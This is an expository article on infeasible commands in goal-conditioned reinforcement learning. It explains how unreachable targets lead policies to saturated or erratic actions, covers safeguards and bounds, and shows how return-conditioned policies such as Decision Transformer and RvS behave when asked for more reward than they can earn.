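# Infeasible targets in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

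## What a command is and when it cannot be met

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot arm, the joint angles and the position of an object on the table) and takes an action, such as moving the gripper a few centimetres. The environment then enters a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that picks actions. It is now usually a neural network that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run. Training adjusts the network to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by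 a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy for many jobs by adding a second input, the command (also called the target or goal), which specifies the outcome to produce. An operator or another program can then change the command, for example to set a new position for a box or a higher running speed. But the policy accepts any numbers in the right format as a command, including numbers that describe an outcome the agent cannot bring about.

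### The goal-conditioned policy and its reward

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of action a in state s under command g. Its objective is the ordinary one with the command added. Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020), in *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, state it as maximising the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ]

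During training, the expectation is over the starting states, the randomness in the environment and the policy, and the commands the designer chooses to sample.

The reward r now depends on g. A sparse reward indicates only whether the agent has succeeded. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) attaches to each command a yes-or-no test on states. The reward is 0 when the current state passes and −1 at every step when it fails. The robot-arm tasks in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) follow this scheme, with a reward of 0 if the object lies within 5 cm of the target position and −1 otherwise. Other papers, including *A tale of two goals* (2025), use a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Under that convention, a policy that reaches the goal after h steps has a return of γʰ, as Ding, Phielipp and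 colleagues (2019) note in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*.

A distance-based reward grows as the agent gets nearer to the command. The simplest form is the negative squared distance, −‖s − g‖². Kanu and colleagues measure the distance between compressed encodings of two camera images, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor measure of how far apart two scenes are. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses exp(−(v_cmd − v)²) for a sprinting four-legged robot. This reward equals 1 when the actual velocity v matches the commanded velocity v_cmd and falls towards 0 as the two diverge. Distance-based rewards give the agent something to learn from at every step, but they also favour the direct route. Plappert and colleagues note that a robotic hand may do better to grasp an object properly before turning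 it, which a reward for immediate progress discourages.

The two rewards have different effects when a command cannot be met, for example when the target position lies beyond the arm's reach. Under the sparse reward, every policy collects −1 at every step, so the objective does not rank any behaviour above another. The distance-based reward still gives the best score to the policy that holds the gripper nearest to the target, though the nearest point by the designer's measure may be a poor substitute for what the user wanted.

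### Hindsight relabelling

Sparse rewards slow learning because an untrained agent almost never succeeds. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the command is a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random will in practice receive only a reward of −1.

Hindsight relabelling trains the agent on a past trajectory as if the outcome it reached had been the command. Suppose a hockey player shoots at the net and the puck passes to the right of it. The same movements would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, and the player can learn from that. Ding and colleagues write a failed step as (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, g, r = 0) and its relabelled copy as (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, g′ = sₜ₊₁, r = 1), so only the command g and the reward r change. The copy is valid because the command affects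 which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them.

Depending on the method, the substitute command is the last state of the episode, a random later state from the same episode, or a state from anywhere in the training history. Methods also differ in whether they keep the command the agent missed. Andrychowicz and colleagues keep the original trajectory, including the failure, alongside the relabelled one. Goal-conditioned supervised learning, a later method, drops rewards and trains the network to imitate the recorded action under the substitute command by maximising log π(aₜ | sₜ, g′). Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) object in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* that this loses information. If an agent sets out from A for B and ends at C, the method treats the trip as a good example of how to reach C and discards the fact that these actions did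 not lead to B.

All versions of relabelling can supply only commands that the agent has already achieved. They use a function that takes a state and returns a command which that state satisfies, and they apply it to states the agent has visited. Relabelling therefore never produces a command that no state satisfies, so the network's response to such a command is extrapolated and can do harm.

### What a command can look like

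The most common command is a goal state, or a few properties of one. In the tasks of Plappert and colleagues, the command is three numbers for the desired position of a box, seven for the position and rotation of a block held in a robotic hand, or fifteen for the positions of five fingertips. The command can also be a picture. In the system of Kanu and colleagues, a high-level policy turns an instruction such as "move blue puck onto landmark" into an encoded image of the desired scene, and a low-level policy moves the arm to make the scene match. A network generates that image, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that it shows an arrangement the pucks can take.

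A second form of command is a velocity or pose that the agent must maintain while the command is active. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (Margolis, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller trained for the MIT Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot. A human operator uses a remote control to command its forward speed, sideways speed and turn rate. The velocity-tracking humanoid policy in *Mind Your Steps* (2026) also takes a target height for the robot's base. In *Learning Accurate End-Effector Trajectory Tracking with Inertial Feedback for a Quadruped Manipulator* (2026), the command for an arm mounted on a walking robot is a whole path, and the arm's joints must be able to reach every position along it in one continuous motion.

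The command can also be a total reward to earn, which a return-conditioned policy takes as input. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the command consists of a desired return and the number of steps in which to earn it. The program subtracts each reward from the desired return as it comes in, leaving the return-to-go. The training data come from hindsight here too. The algorithm in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) picks a moment in a recorded episode, adds up the rewards from there to the end, and treats that sum and the number of steps remaining as the command the agent was following when it acted.

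### Four ways a command can be infeasible

The feasible set contains the commands that an agent can meet from its current state, but this definition doesn't specify the agent's policy or how much time it has. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) specifies both. Let D be the number of steps that policy π needs to reach target g from state s. The target is feasible within τ steps if the probability that D ≤ τ is greater than zero, and infeasible otherwise. Feasibility therefore depends on the state, the policy and the target together. *SUN* (2026) uses a stricter notion of infeasibility, calling a goal unreachable when every policy in a whole class has probability zero of ever arriving at it. The value of such a goal, the expected γʰ from above, is also zero. Under both definitions, a goal that the agent reaches once in a million attempts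 counts as feasible, so a practical system needs a probability threshold above zero.

Some commands describe states that cannot exist. Zhao and colleagues study agents that plan with a generator, a network that proposes intermediate targets and sometimes produces images of situations that the environment's rules exclude. Their test environment is a small grid world in which the agent looks for a sword and a shield to fight a monster. A picture of that world with no agent in it looks much like a picture of a possible state, but no sequence of actions leads there from any starting point. Commanding a return higher than the environment can ever give is another form of the same error.

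Other commands describe a real state that the agent cannot reach from where it is. In the sword-and-shield world, the agent cannot drop an item once it has picked it up, so after taking the sword it cannot return to a state without it. A goal is also unreachable when something it requires is missing. The Little-Zoo environment in *MAGELLAN* (2025), a paper on language-model agents that set their own goals, includes goals of growing a plant or an animal. These goals all require water, so they are impossible in a scene without it. Whether a velocity command can be met also depends on the time allowed, since a robot that can sprint at 12 m/s cannot reach that speed from a standstill in a fraction of a second.

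A command can also fail because its parts conflict, even when each is achievable alone. The Mini Cheetah can run fast in a straight line and can spin fast on the spot, but doing both at once is far harder because of centrifugal force. A body that moves at speed v while turning at rate ω needs a sideways acceleration of v·ω, and friction with the ground can supply at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g here is gravity, 9.8 m/s². Tao and colleagues found that their robot's stable range roughly follows this limit, v·ω ≈ μg. A command of 4 m/s with a turn rate of 5 rad/s requires 20 m/s², and so a friction coefficient of about 2, which is more than ordinary ground provides. The limit is even lower on ice, so the same command can be feasible on one surface and infeasible on another.

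In the last case, some policy could meet the command, but the one in use cannot. In one task from Plappert and colleagues, a puck sits on a long slippery table and the target is out of the arm's reach, so the robot has to strike the puck and let it slide. This command is infeasible for a policy that has only learned to push, though the robot is capable of carrying it out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a practical difficulty in two-level systems, where a high-level policy may set subgoals that the low-level policy cannot achieve. More training can fix this kind of infeasibility, but it cannot help when the command is a picture of an impossible world. The distinction also affects what a success rate means. Ding and colleagues score a policy by the share of feasible goals it reaches, so the score reflects the policy's own failures and excludes impossible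 goals.

### Infeasible and out-of-distribution commands

An out-of-distribution command is one unlike those seen in training. Many commands are both out of distribution and impossible, but the first doesn't imply the second, because the designer chooses the training range. For example, *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) draws each speed uniformly from −1 to 1 m/s and each turn rate from −1 to 1 rad/s. A command of 1.2 m/s is out of distribution there only because of that choice.

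Commands to the Mini Cheetah robot illustrate every combination. One of the training schemes that Margolis and colleagues consider draws forward speed uniformly from −4 to 4 m/s and turn rate, independently, from −5 to 5 rad/s. In the table, these intervals are the training range, and a command is feasible if some policy for this robot could meet it on ordinary flat ground.

| | Feasible | Infeasible |
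|---|---|---|
| **In distribution** | Walk straight ahead at 1 m/s | Run at 4 m/s while turning at 5 rad/s |
| **Out of distribution** | Spin on the spot at 5.7 rad/s, which the robot has done | Run at 20 m/s, about five times the robot's top speed |

A range check misses only the top right cell, where both numbers lie within their limits. A designer who draws the two numbers independently will unintentionally include many such pairs in training. The command range for Tao and colleagues' robot also includes such pairs. It extends to 12 m/s and 1 rad/s, and reaching both at once requires a friction coefficient of about 1.2.

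Infeasibility can also be hard to detect when the command is familiar. In the sword-and-shield world, "hold neither item" may be a common target in the training data, but it becomes infeasible once the agent has the sword. The command is then unfamiliar only in combination with the current state.

The bottom left cell shows why a command should not be rejected just because it is unfamiliar. For its out-of-distribution tests, *Learning Accurate End-Effector Trajectory Tracking with Inertial Feedback for a Quadruped Manipulator* keeps the same workspace and path-generation procedure but raises the limits on speed and acceleration. The arm's joints can still form every position on those paths. Whether the policy can keep up has to be measured, and rejecting the commands in advance would prevent that.

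A designer can handle infeasible commands before the policy acts by rejecting, clipping or projecting them. Rejecting a command means not acting on it because it is judged infeasible, as Zhao and colleagues do with targets their planners propose. Clipping limits each component of a command to a fixed range. For example, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* caps the desired return at an estimate of the highest return possible in the environment. Projecting replaces an infeasible command with the closest feasible one under a chosen measure of distance.

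## How an unreachable command produces extreme actions

If no filter catches an infeasible command, the policy network still returns an action, often a motor command at its maximum. One cause is that neural networks can produce very large outputs for inputs far from their training data. The other is that the feedback error, which normally shrinks as the agent nears its target, never falls to zero when the target is unreachable.

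### What training leaves undetermined

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss averaged over the states and commands in the data, so two networks that behave identically on those states and commands have the same loss, however much they differ on other commands. The response to an unseen command therefore depends on the network's structure and its random initial weights.

A cart on a rail is enough to show the problem. Let s be its position in metres, g the commanded position and u the speed that the network requests from the motor. A wall stands at 1 m, and during training both s and g lie between 0 and 1 m, so the error e = g − s lies between −1 and 1. The network consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them can represent the simple controller u = 2(g − s):

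u_A = 2·max(0, e) − 2·max(0, −e)

Network B has one more unit:

u_B = u_A − 5·max(0, e − 1)

In training, e never exceeds 1, so the extra unit always outputs zero and the two networks have the same loss. A ReLU that outputs zero on every example receives no gradient, so training cannot correct the unit. It keeps its random initial weight of −5 unless the designer adds a penalty that shrinks all weights. Suppose an operator on the far side of the wall commands g = 5 while the cart is at s = 0. Network A outputs 10, while Network B outputs 10 − 20 = −10, which sends the cart in the opposite direction. Neither network produced an output larger than 2 in training.

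### From a distant command to a saturated motor

Policy networks used in practice have the same ingredients in larger numbers. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ReRoGCRL*, join the state and the goal into one vector and pass it through three layers of 256 ReLUs. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and on each piece the output is a linear function of the input. Shi and Li (2026), in *Topological Necessities*, write the slope of a network with L layers as

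J(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x) W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁(x) W₁

The W are the weight matrices. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit active at input x and a 0 for every inactive one. Shi and Li apply the formula to a network that measures distances, but it holds for any network of this kind, including a policy.

Suppose the state stays fixed and the command moves away from the data along a ray, g = g₀ + t·v. The input to each first-layer unit is a linear function of t, so it changes sign at most once. Beyond the last of these changes, the whole first layer is linear in t, and the same argument then applies to the second layer and to every later one. Past some value T no unit switches on or off again. The matrices D stop changing, J becomes constant, and the output follows a straight line:

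z(t) = z(T) + (t − T)·J_g·v

J_g is the part of J that multiplies the command. Unless J_g·v is zero, the output grows without limit. Shi and Li show that J can be no larger than the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector. This limits how steeply the output grows but not how large it can get. With smooth units such as tanh, which level off for large inputs, the output approaches a constant, though that constant can be large.

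Motors have limits, so designers usually squash the output z, for example with u = u_max·tanh(z), or cut it off at ±u_max. Since tanh(3) is 0.995, an output that grows linearly soon brings the motor within half a per cent of its limit and keeps it there, which is called saturation. On a robot with several motors, each motor's output has its own slope, so a sufficiently distant command drives every motor with a nonzero slope to full power in one direction or the other. Twelve motors have 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations of directions, and training did nothing to select a sensible one. Saturation also makes the robot less responsive to its surroundings. At z = 3 the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so a change in the observed state that would normally alter the action barely affects it.

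The cart shows when saturation does harm. Suppose the motor delivers at most 1 m/s and network A controls it.

| Commanded position | Raw output at the start | Final position | Raw output there | Speed the motor attempts there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 1.6 | 0.8 m | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 m | 2.2 | 1 m, at the wall | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s |
| 5 m | 10 | 1 m, at the wall | 8 | 1 m/s, the limit |

All three runs begin at full speed, which is reasonable because the cart is far from its target. They differ once the cart has gone as far as it can. With the feasible command, the motor stops. With the command just past the wall, the motor keeps pushing gently, and with the distant one it pushes at its limit until the command changes. For a target beyond the wall, the final output is K(g − s_wall), where K is the controller's gain, here 2. The output saturates when the target is more than u_max/K, or 0.5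 m, past the wall. Whether an infeasible command produces an extreme final action therefore depends on how far the target is beyond the wall.

### A bound that holds near the training commands

Shi and Li prove a formal version of the first part of this argument. In their system, a planner passes a subgoal w to a low-level policy π(a | s, w). The policy is trained by hindsight relabelling, using states from slightly later in the same recorded trajectory as subgoals. The execution error δ(s, w) is the expected remaining distance to the subgoal after the agent acts, measured along a path through free space.

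Let μ be the distribution of training subgoals that lie ahead on the planned route, and ν the distribution of subgoals that the planner issues. The theorem is

E[δ(s, w)] ≤ ε + L·W₁(ν, μ), with w drawn from ν.

The term ε is the error on training subgoals, and L is the fastest rate at which the error can change as the subgoal moves. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the issued subgoals would have to move for their distribution to match the training one. The proof pairs issued subgoals with training subgoals so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. The error on an issued subgoal can exceed the error on its partner by at most L times the distance between them, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound. With ε = 0.1 m and L = 2, subgoals that lie 0.05 m from the training distribution have an expected error of at most 0.2 m. At a distance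 of 4 m the bound is 8.1 m, which is too loose to be useful.

Shi and Li need three assumptions:

- **Accuracy in training.** The expected error on training subgoals stays below ε along every planned route, and not merely on average over all of them. Shi and Li take this as given for the low-level policy.
- **Lipschitz error.** Moving the subgoal by a distance d changes the error by at most L·d.
- **Coverage.** The recorded data include subgoals just ahead of every state on the route. In their experiments Shi and Li check for at least four.

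Infeasible commands break the Lipschitz assumption. Near the training data, the weights of the policy network keep L moderate. Outside it, as Shi and Li note, the error "can be arbitrarily large". The error δ is measured along a route the agent could travel, but the assumption uses the straight-line distance the subgoal moves. If a subgoal moves 10 cm from one side of a thin wall to the other and the way round is 20 m long, L has to be about 200. If the wall seals the goal off, no finite L is large enough, so there is no bound.

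The theorem also bounds the distance to the subgoal, not the size of the action. Even a perfect policy has a large δ when it cannot approach its target, though the agent may be standing still. Extreme actions come from the shape of the network and the limits of the motors, which the theorem does not cover.

Shi and Li compare four ways of choosing subgoals for a four-legged robot in a simulated maze, and the results agree with the bound. Recorded states that moved in the right direction gave 90% success. Replacing such a state's position with a point on the route lowered success to 77%, probably because the new position no longer matched the recorded velocity. Combining the robot's current posture with a position further along the route gave 67%, and arbitrary recorded states gave 62%. This is weak evidence for the formula itself, because Shi and Li estimate the Wasserstein distances by argument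 instead of measuring them, so the results only show that two rankings of four items match.

Giving a low-level policy a kind of command it did not train on can sharply reduce its success rate. In a simulated cube-moving task, a policy trained on final goals succeeded 79.6% of the time, but only 12.8% of the time when given the planner's intermediate waypoints.

Unfamiliarity does not explain every failure with distant targets. In another maze test, Shi and Li replaced nearby waypoints with the next narrow passage on the route, and success on one task fell from 96.7% to 84.0%. They first attributed the drop to the passages lying outside the training distribution. But a low-level policy retrained with the passages as its targets still scored 3.7 percentage points below the same kind of policy trained on nearby waypoints. They concluded that the robot depends on a new nearby target at every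 step, and that the distribution mismatch did not cause the drop.

### Why the error does not correct itself

When the command is feasible, feedback corrects many mistakes. As the cart approaches 0.8 m, its error and the output both fall, and if it overshoots, the output changes sign and brings the cart back. With g = 5, the error stays at 4 m after contact, so the raw output is still 8 after a minute.

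Controllers that also add up past errors behave worse. After ten seconds at the wall, such a controller has accumulated 40 metre-seconds of error. It keeps pushing after the operator withdraws the command, until errors in the other direction cancel the sum. Engineers call this integrator windup. A policy network without memory has no such sum, but a return-conditioned policy can show a similar effect, because its return-to-go stays high when expected rewards don't arrive, even as the remaining time runs out.

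In Network B, feedback makes the error grow. From s = 0 with g = 5, it drives the cart away from the wall at full speed. After one second the error is 6 m and the raw output is −13, and after two seconds they are 7 m and −16. By then the cart has also left the stretch of rail used in training, so the state, like the command, is outside the training range. A robot that stays at the wall may also enter states that were absent from training, with new joint positions and slipping feet, because few training episodes include long periods of pushing at full power against an obstacle.

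Shi and Li extend their bound to a whole run of H steps. If errors add up linearly, the probability of ending outside a goal region of radius R is at most

H·C·δ̄ / R

where δ̄ is the bound on the error per step and C describes how strongly one step's error disturbs later states. With R = 1 m, C = 0.01 and 100 steps, an error of 0.1 m per step gives a failure probability of at most 10%. An error of 1 m per step raises the bound to 100%, which rules nothing out.

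They also prove that the agent arrives in a finite number of steps if it stays close to states in the data and makes progress on average. An infeasible command violates both conditions. The planner always sets a waypoint at least a distance ℓ ahead, so the guaranteed progress per step is ℓ minus the distance by which the agent misses the waypoint, minus some smaller errors. An agent blocked by a wall misses by the full ℓ every time, so its guaranteed progress is zero or less.

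Shi and Li tested such a wall by placing a solid barrier across a maze corridor after they had computed subgoals that led a simulated humanoid through it. With the old subgoals, the humanoid succeeded in 7.3% of episodes. After they removed the blocked trajectories from the data and recomputed the subgoals, it succeeded in 92.0%, close to the 96.7% it had achieved without the wall. The old subgoals came from recorded, successful trajectories, so they were ordinary commands that became infeasible because the maze changed. We can't tell from a success rate whether the humanoid pressed against the wall, fell over or stood still, so the experiment confirms that the system fails to recover but does not test the prediction of saturated motors.

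### How the reward shapes the response

Infeasible commands sometimes occur in training, for instance when the designer samples from too wide a range. The policy then gets some feedback on them, and what it learns depends on the reward.

With a sparse reward of 1 for success and a discount factor γ, a goal h steps away is worth γʰ. If a wrong move adds two steps, the right move is worth γʰ − γʰ⁺² more than the wrong one. With γ = 0.99, this gap is 0.018 for a goal 10 steps away, 0.007 at 100 steps and 0.0001 at 500 steps. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) identifies this shrinking gap as one reason a policy learns little about its next action from distant goals. An unreachable goal is the limiting case, where the gap is zero.

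The policy's response to an unreachable goal comes from noise and from its training on other commands, which share the same weights. Noise alone can produce an extreme action. If every action's true value is zero but the learned estimate for full speed to the left happens to be 0.001 higher than the others, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose that action.

Some algorithms also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which might seem to prevent this. Zhou and colleagues analyse a policy of the form

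π(a | s, g) ∝ p(a | s, g)·exp(Q(s, a, g)/α)

where p is how often action a occurs in the data when the agent in state s later reached g, Q is the estimated value, and α sets how much the value counts. If Q is the same for every action, the exponential cancels and the policy simply follows p. For a merely distant goal, this gives ordinary recorded behaviour. For a goal that no trajectory ever reached, the data do not define p, and the policy again depends on how a network extrapolates.

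The same problem can occur outside robotics. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) applies goal conditioning to drug discovery to explore the whole range of trade-offs between the properties of candidate molecules. A command specifies a region of that range, and some regions may contain no molecule. If the requested region is empty and the reward is zero everywhere outside it, every molecule the system can build scores zero, so a near miss scores no higher than a molecule with none of the desired properties.

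A distance-based reward favours getting as close as possible to an unreachable goal. Under the reward −|g − s|, the cart with g = 5 does best by going to the wall, where it receives −4 at each step. It receives −4 whether the motor is off or at full power, because its position is the same, so the reward alone does not train the policy to stop pushing. An effort penalty of 0.1·u² would lower the reward at full power by 0.1 per step, and a policy trained on unreachable commands could then learn to switch the motor off at the wall. The penalty has no effect on commands that never appeared in training.

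Some distance-based rewards no longer rank outcomes usefully when the target is far from the feasible set. Tao and colleagues, for example, use the velocity reward exp(−(v_cmd − v)²). If a robot can run at 12 m/s at most and the command is 13 m/s, running at 12 earns 0.37 and running at 11 earns 0.02, so the reward clearly favours the faster speed. Under a command of 20 m/s, even the top speed earns only about 10⁻²⁸. This is indistinguishable from zero to a learning algorithm, so the reward in effect becomes a sparse one that the agent never receives.

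### Missing data without infeasibility, and attacks on the input

The humanoid in the blocked maze failed on familiar commands that had become infeasible. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which the goal was easy to reach but absent from the data. The agent moves through a 13 × 13 grid divided into four rooms. It plans with a learned world model, a network that predicts how each action will change a compressed encoding of the scene. The planner tries action sequences in this model to find one that ends at the goal.

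During data collection, every episode stopped as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started from the goal cell. When Li and colleagues decoded the agent's position from the network's encoding, the error was about 0.005 cells everywhere except at the goal, where it was 10.5 cells. No imagined plan could appear to end at the goal, and the success rate was 0.00. When they let the data-collecting agent walk through the goal cell and continue, the success rate rose to 1.00 for both versions of the model and in every training run.

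The experiment shows that missing data can cause complete failure even when the command is feasible. The usual checks did not reveal the problem, because the model's prediction accuracy on familiar states was excellent before the change and did not improve after it. The system is a planner, and a goal-conditioned policy does not imagine plans, but either can fail because its network had no training on the one input the task depends on.

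Even inputs close to the training data can cause trouble. Yin and colleagues attack goal-conditioned policies by changing each number in the input by at most 0.1. They search for changes that make the network's internal features resemble those of a reference input with its signs flipped. The attack can alter the observed state, the goal or both, but in their main results it alters only the state. Their labels "state" and "goal" refer to the part of the reference input whose sign they flip.

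In a task where a robot arm moves its gripper to a target, the attack cut the discounted return of a policy trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, from 29.9 to 1.9. On the same task, the return of a policy trained by goal-conditioned supervised learning fell from 22.0 to 21.0 at worst, so the vulnerability depends on the training method. The policies received feasible, unaltered targets throughout. These results therefore show sensitivity to the observed state, but they do not test how a policy responds to an impossible command.

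### When erratic action does not follow

A policy that ignores its command cannot respond to an unreachable one with extreme actions. In the formula for the ray, this is the case J_g·v = 0, where the output stays constant however far away the command is. Training can unintentionally make a policy less sensitive to its command. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly the actions of trained policies responded to small changes in the goal and in the state. Policies trained on more distant goals responded less to the goal and more to the state, even when the test goal was close.

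One explanation for a policy's weak response to a goal is that the goal carries little information about the next action. A robot that has to place three objects can do so in up to six orders and reach the same final arrangement, so the arrangement reveals little about which object to pick up first. Mixing unrelated states into the training goals also weakened the response. Training on many commands unrelated to what the agent does may therefore produce a policy that responds only weakly to any command.

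Such a policy takes milder actions but is less useful. When Zhou and colleagues used an ideal planner to supply nearby, feasible subgoals, policies that imitated recorded actions still performed much worse if they had been trained on distant goals. The drop was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Performance improved across 16 simulated environments when they trained policies to copy the sensitivities of a policy that had learned only from nearby goals. Greater sensitivity to the goal presumably also means a stronger reaction to an infeasible one, although their tests used goals that the agent could reach. Low sensitivity does not guarantee safety either, because they measured it at goals drawn from the data, and the slope there does not determine the slope far from the data. Network B, for example, has a slope of 2 throughout its training range and −3 beyond it.

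An unreachable command also need not cause erratic action if another part of the system enforces limits. If a supervisor cuts the cart's power once it has failed to move for half a second, the motor pushes against the wall for only that long, whatever the network outputs. Shi and Li's system includes a monitor of this type, which detects when the agent has stalled or drifted from its route, locates it again on the map built from the data and chooses a new subgoal. Lower limits on force or speed also help, because they cap the damage a saturated motor can do. These measures protect the equipment and the people near it, but the user who asked for 5 m still gets 1 m, and won't know why unless the system reports that it could not carry out the command.

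## Asking a policy for more reward than it can earn

A return-conditioned policy can easily receive an infeasible command because the operator rarely knows the highest total reward an environment offers, whereas they can see that a target position lies behind a wall. The operator also has a reason to ask for too much. The policies discussed here learn offline from a fixed set of recorded episodes, many of them mediocre. To get better behaviour than the recordings contain, the operator has to ask for a return that none of them reached.

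### Two policies that take a return as input

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treat acting as predicting the next item in a sequence. Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it reads each episode as

g₁, s₁, a₁, g₂, s₂, a₂, …

where g now stands for the return-to-go. Each item is a token. The network combines tokens through attention, a weighted average whose weights it computes from the tokens themselves. In the simulated-robot tasks it reads the last 20 steps and predicts the next action. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions:

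L_DT = E[ (1/T) Σₜ (aₜ − π(recent g, s and a))² ]

Here T is the number of steps in the episode. As in upside-down reinforcement learning, the returns-to-go come from hindsight during training and from the operator's target when the policy runs, with the update

g(t+1) = g(t) − r(t)

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, asked whether this needs a transformer. RvS stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. Their network has two layers of 1,024 ReLUs and receives only the current state and the command. The command is the average reward to earn per remaining step:

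ω(t) = g(t) / (H − t + 1)

H is the maximum episode length. If an episode ends early, for instance because the robot falls, the missing steps count as zero reward. Emmons and colleagues train the network to maximise the log-probability of the recorded action. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the squared error instead:

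L_RvS = E[ (1/T) Σₜ (aₜ − π(sₜ, ωₜ))² ]

The two objectives agree when the policy is a normal distribution of fixed width.

Both groups test on D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated robots, called hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah. The "medium" datasets come from a policy about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the episodes an agent recorded while training up to that level, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix medium and expert episodes equally. Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. Over twelve such datasets, Emmons and colleagues report an average of 54.7 for RvS and 57.0 for Decision Transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets the similar results as a sign that conditioning on a return matters more than the transformer.

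### How the request drifts during an episode

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and offers at most 3 reward per step, so the maximum return is 300. An operator asks for 500, and the policy earns the maximum of 300.

| Step | Earned so far | Return-to-go | Most that can still be earned | Request per remaining step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 300 | 5 |
| 51 | 150 | 350 | 150 | 7 |
| 91 | 270 | 230 | 30 | 23 |
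| 100 | 297 | 203 | 3 | 203 |

The initial excess of 200 never shrinks, however well the policy does. RvS divides it by fewer and fewer steps, so its command is

ω(t) = 3 + 200/(101 − t)

No recorded episode can have an average above 3, so the last command is about 68 times the largest value in training. A ReLU network's output can grow in proportion to such an input, as in the cart example.

Decision Transformer receives the return-to-go itself, and 203 is an ordinary value for it because about that much reward remains at step 33 of a perfect episode. Only the combination of 203 with step 100 is unfamiliar. The model also receives the step number, so it has the information to tell the two cases apart.

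A feasible target can also become infeasible during an episode. If the operator asks for 300 and the policy earns 2 in the first step, the remaining 99 steps would have to yield 298, but their maximum is 297. If the policy keeps earning 2 per step, the RvS command rises from 3 to 4 at step 51, 12 at step 91 and 102 at step 100. A policy can also earn more than its target. At 3 per step towards a target of 100, the return-to-go is −2 after 34 steps, which is also infeasible if rewards in that environment are never negative.

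### The 2021 tests of target against achieved return

Chen and colleagues gave Decision Transformer a wide range of target returns, on Atari games and on the medium-replay datasets, and recorded the returns it earned. Target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong, halfcheetah and walker2d. On the Atari game Seaquest, the model responded to targets above the best return in its data, which the researchers took as evidence that it can sometimes extrapolate.

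A score above the dataset maximum does not show that a high target caused it. In Decision Transformer's main Seaquest evaluation, the target was 1,450, about five times the dataset maximum, which puts the maximum near 290. Decision Transformer scored 1,129 on average, but the same network trained with no return input scored 969, also far above 290. On Qbert, where the target was again about five times the maximum, the network without a return input did slightly better than Decision Transformer (2,464 against 2,216). Either imitation alone produces much better play than the best recorded episode, or the dataset maximum and the test scores count points differently.

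A policy may not achieve the return it is given as a target, even when that target is feasible. On the medium-expert data for walker2d, Emmons and colleagues found that a target of 100 gave a return of about 70, while a target of 110 gave 105. The dataset contains one cluster of medium episodes and one of expert episodes, and RvS reproduced one or the other, with nothing in between. Emmons and colleagues therefore tuned the target for each dataset, choosing values from 40 to 110. Chen and colleagues also adjusted their targets, using expert-level returns on hopper and walker2d but only half the expert level on halfcheetah. Such tuning requires trial runs in the environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

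### The collapse of RvS beyond its data

Nguyen and colleagues removed the tuning. They trained Decision Transformer and RvS on the three walker2d datasets and increased the target past the highest recorded return. Decision Transformer's performance held up on all three datasets. RvS held up on medium and medium-expert, but on medium-replay its return dropped quickly past a certain target. Most medium-replay episodes have low returns, so the network has few examples of what to do when given a high target.

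Scores fell most on halfcheetah. On its medium-replay data, RvS scored 38.0 when Emmons and colleagues used a tuned target of 40. When Nguyen and colleagues asked for the expert return, 100 on the same scale, it scored −0.4, slightly worse than random actions. On the medium data, it scored 41.6 with the tuned target and 16.2 with the expert return. The two groups trained their networks separately and with different batch sizes, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the target.

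Decision Transformer's stability may come from the way the return enters the network. Its return-to-go is a separate token, so the model can give it almost no attention weight and predict the action from the states and earlier actions. RvS joins the return and the state in one input vector, so it cannot leave the return out. DT-Concat, a variant of Decision Transformer built to test this explanation, merges the state and the return-to-go into a single token at each step. Over ten training runs, its performance depended strongly on the target return and fell quickly once the target was outside the range of the data.

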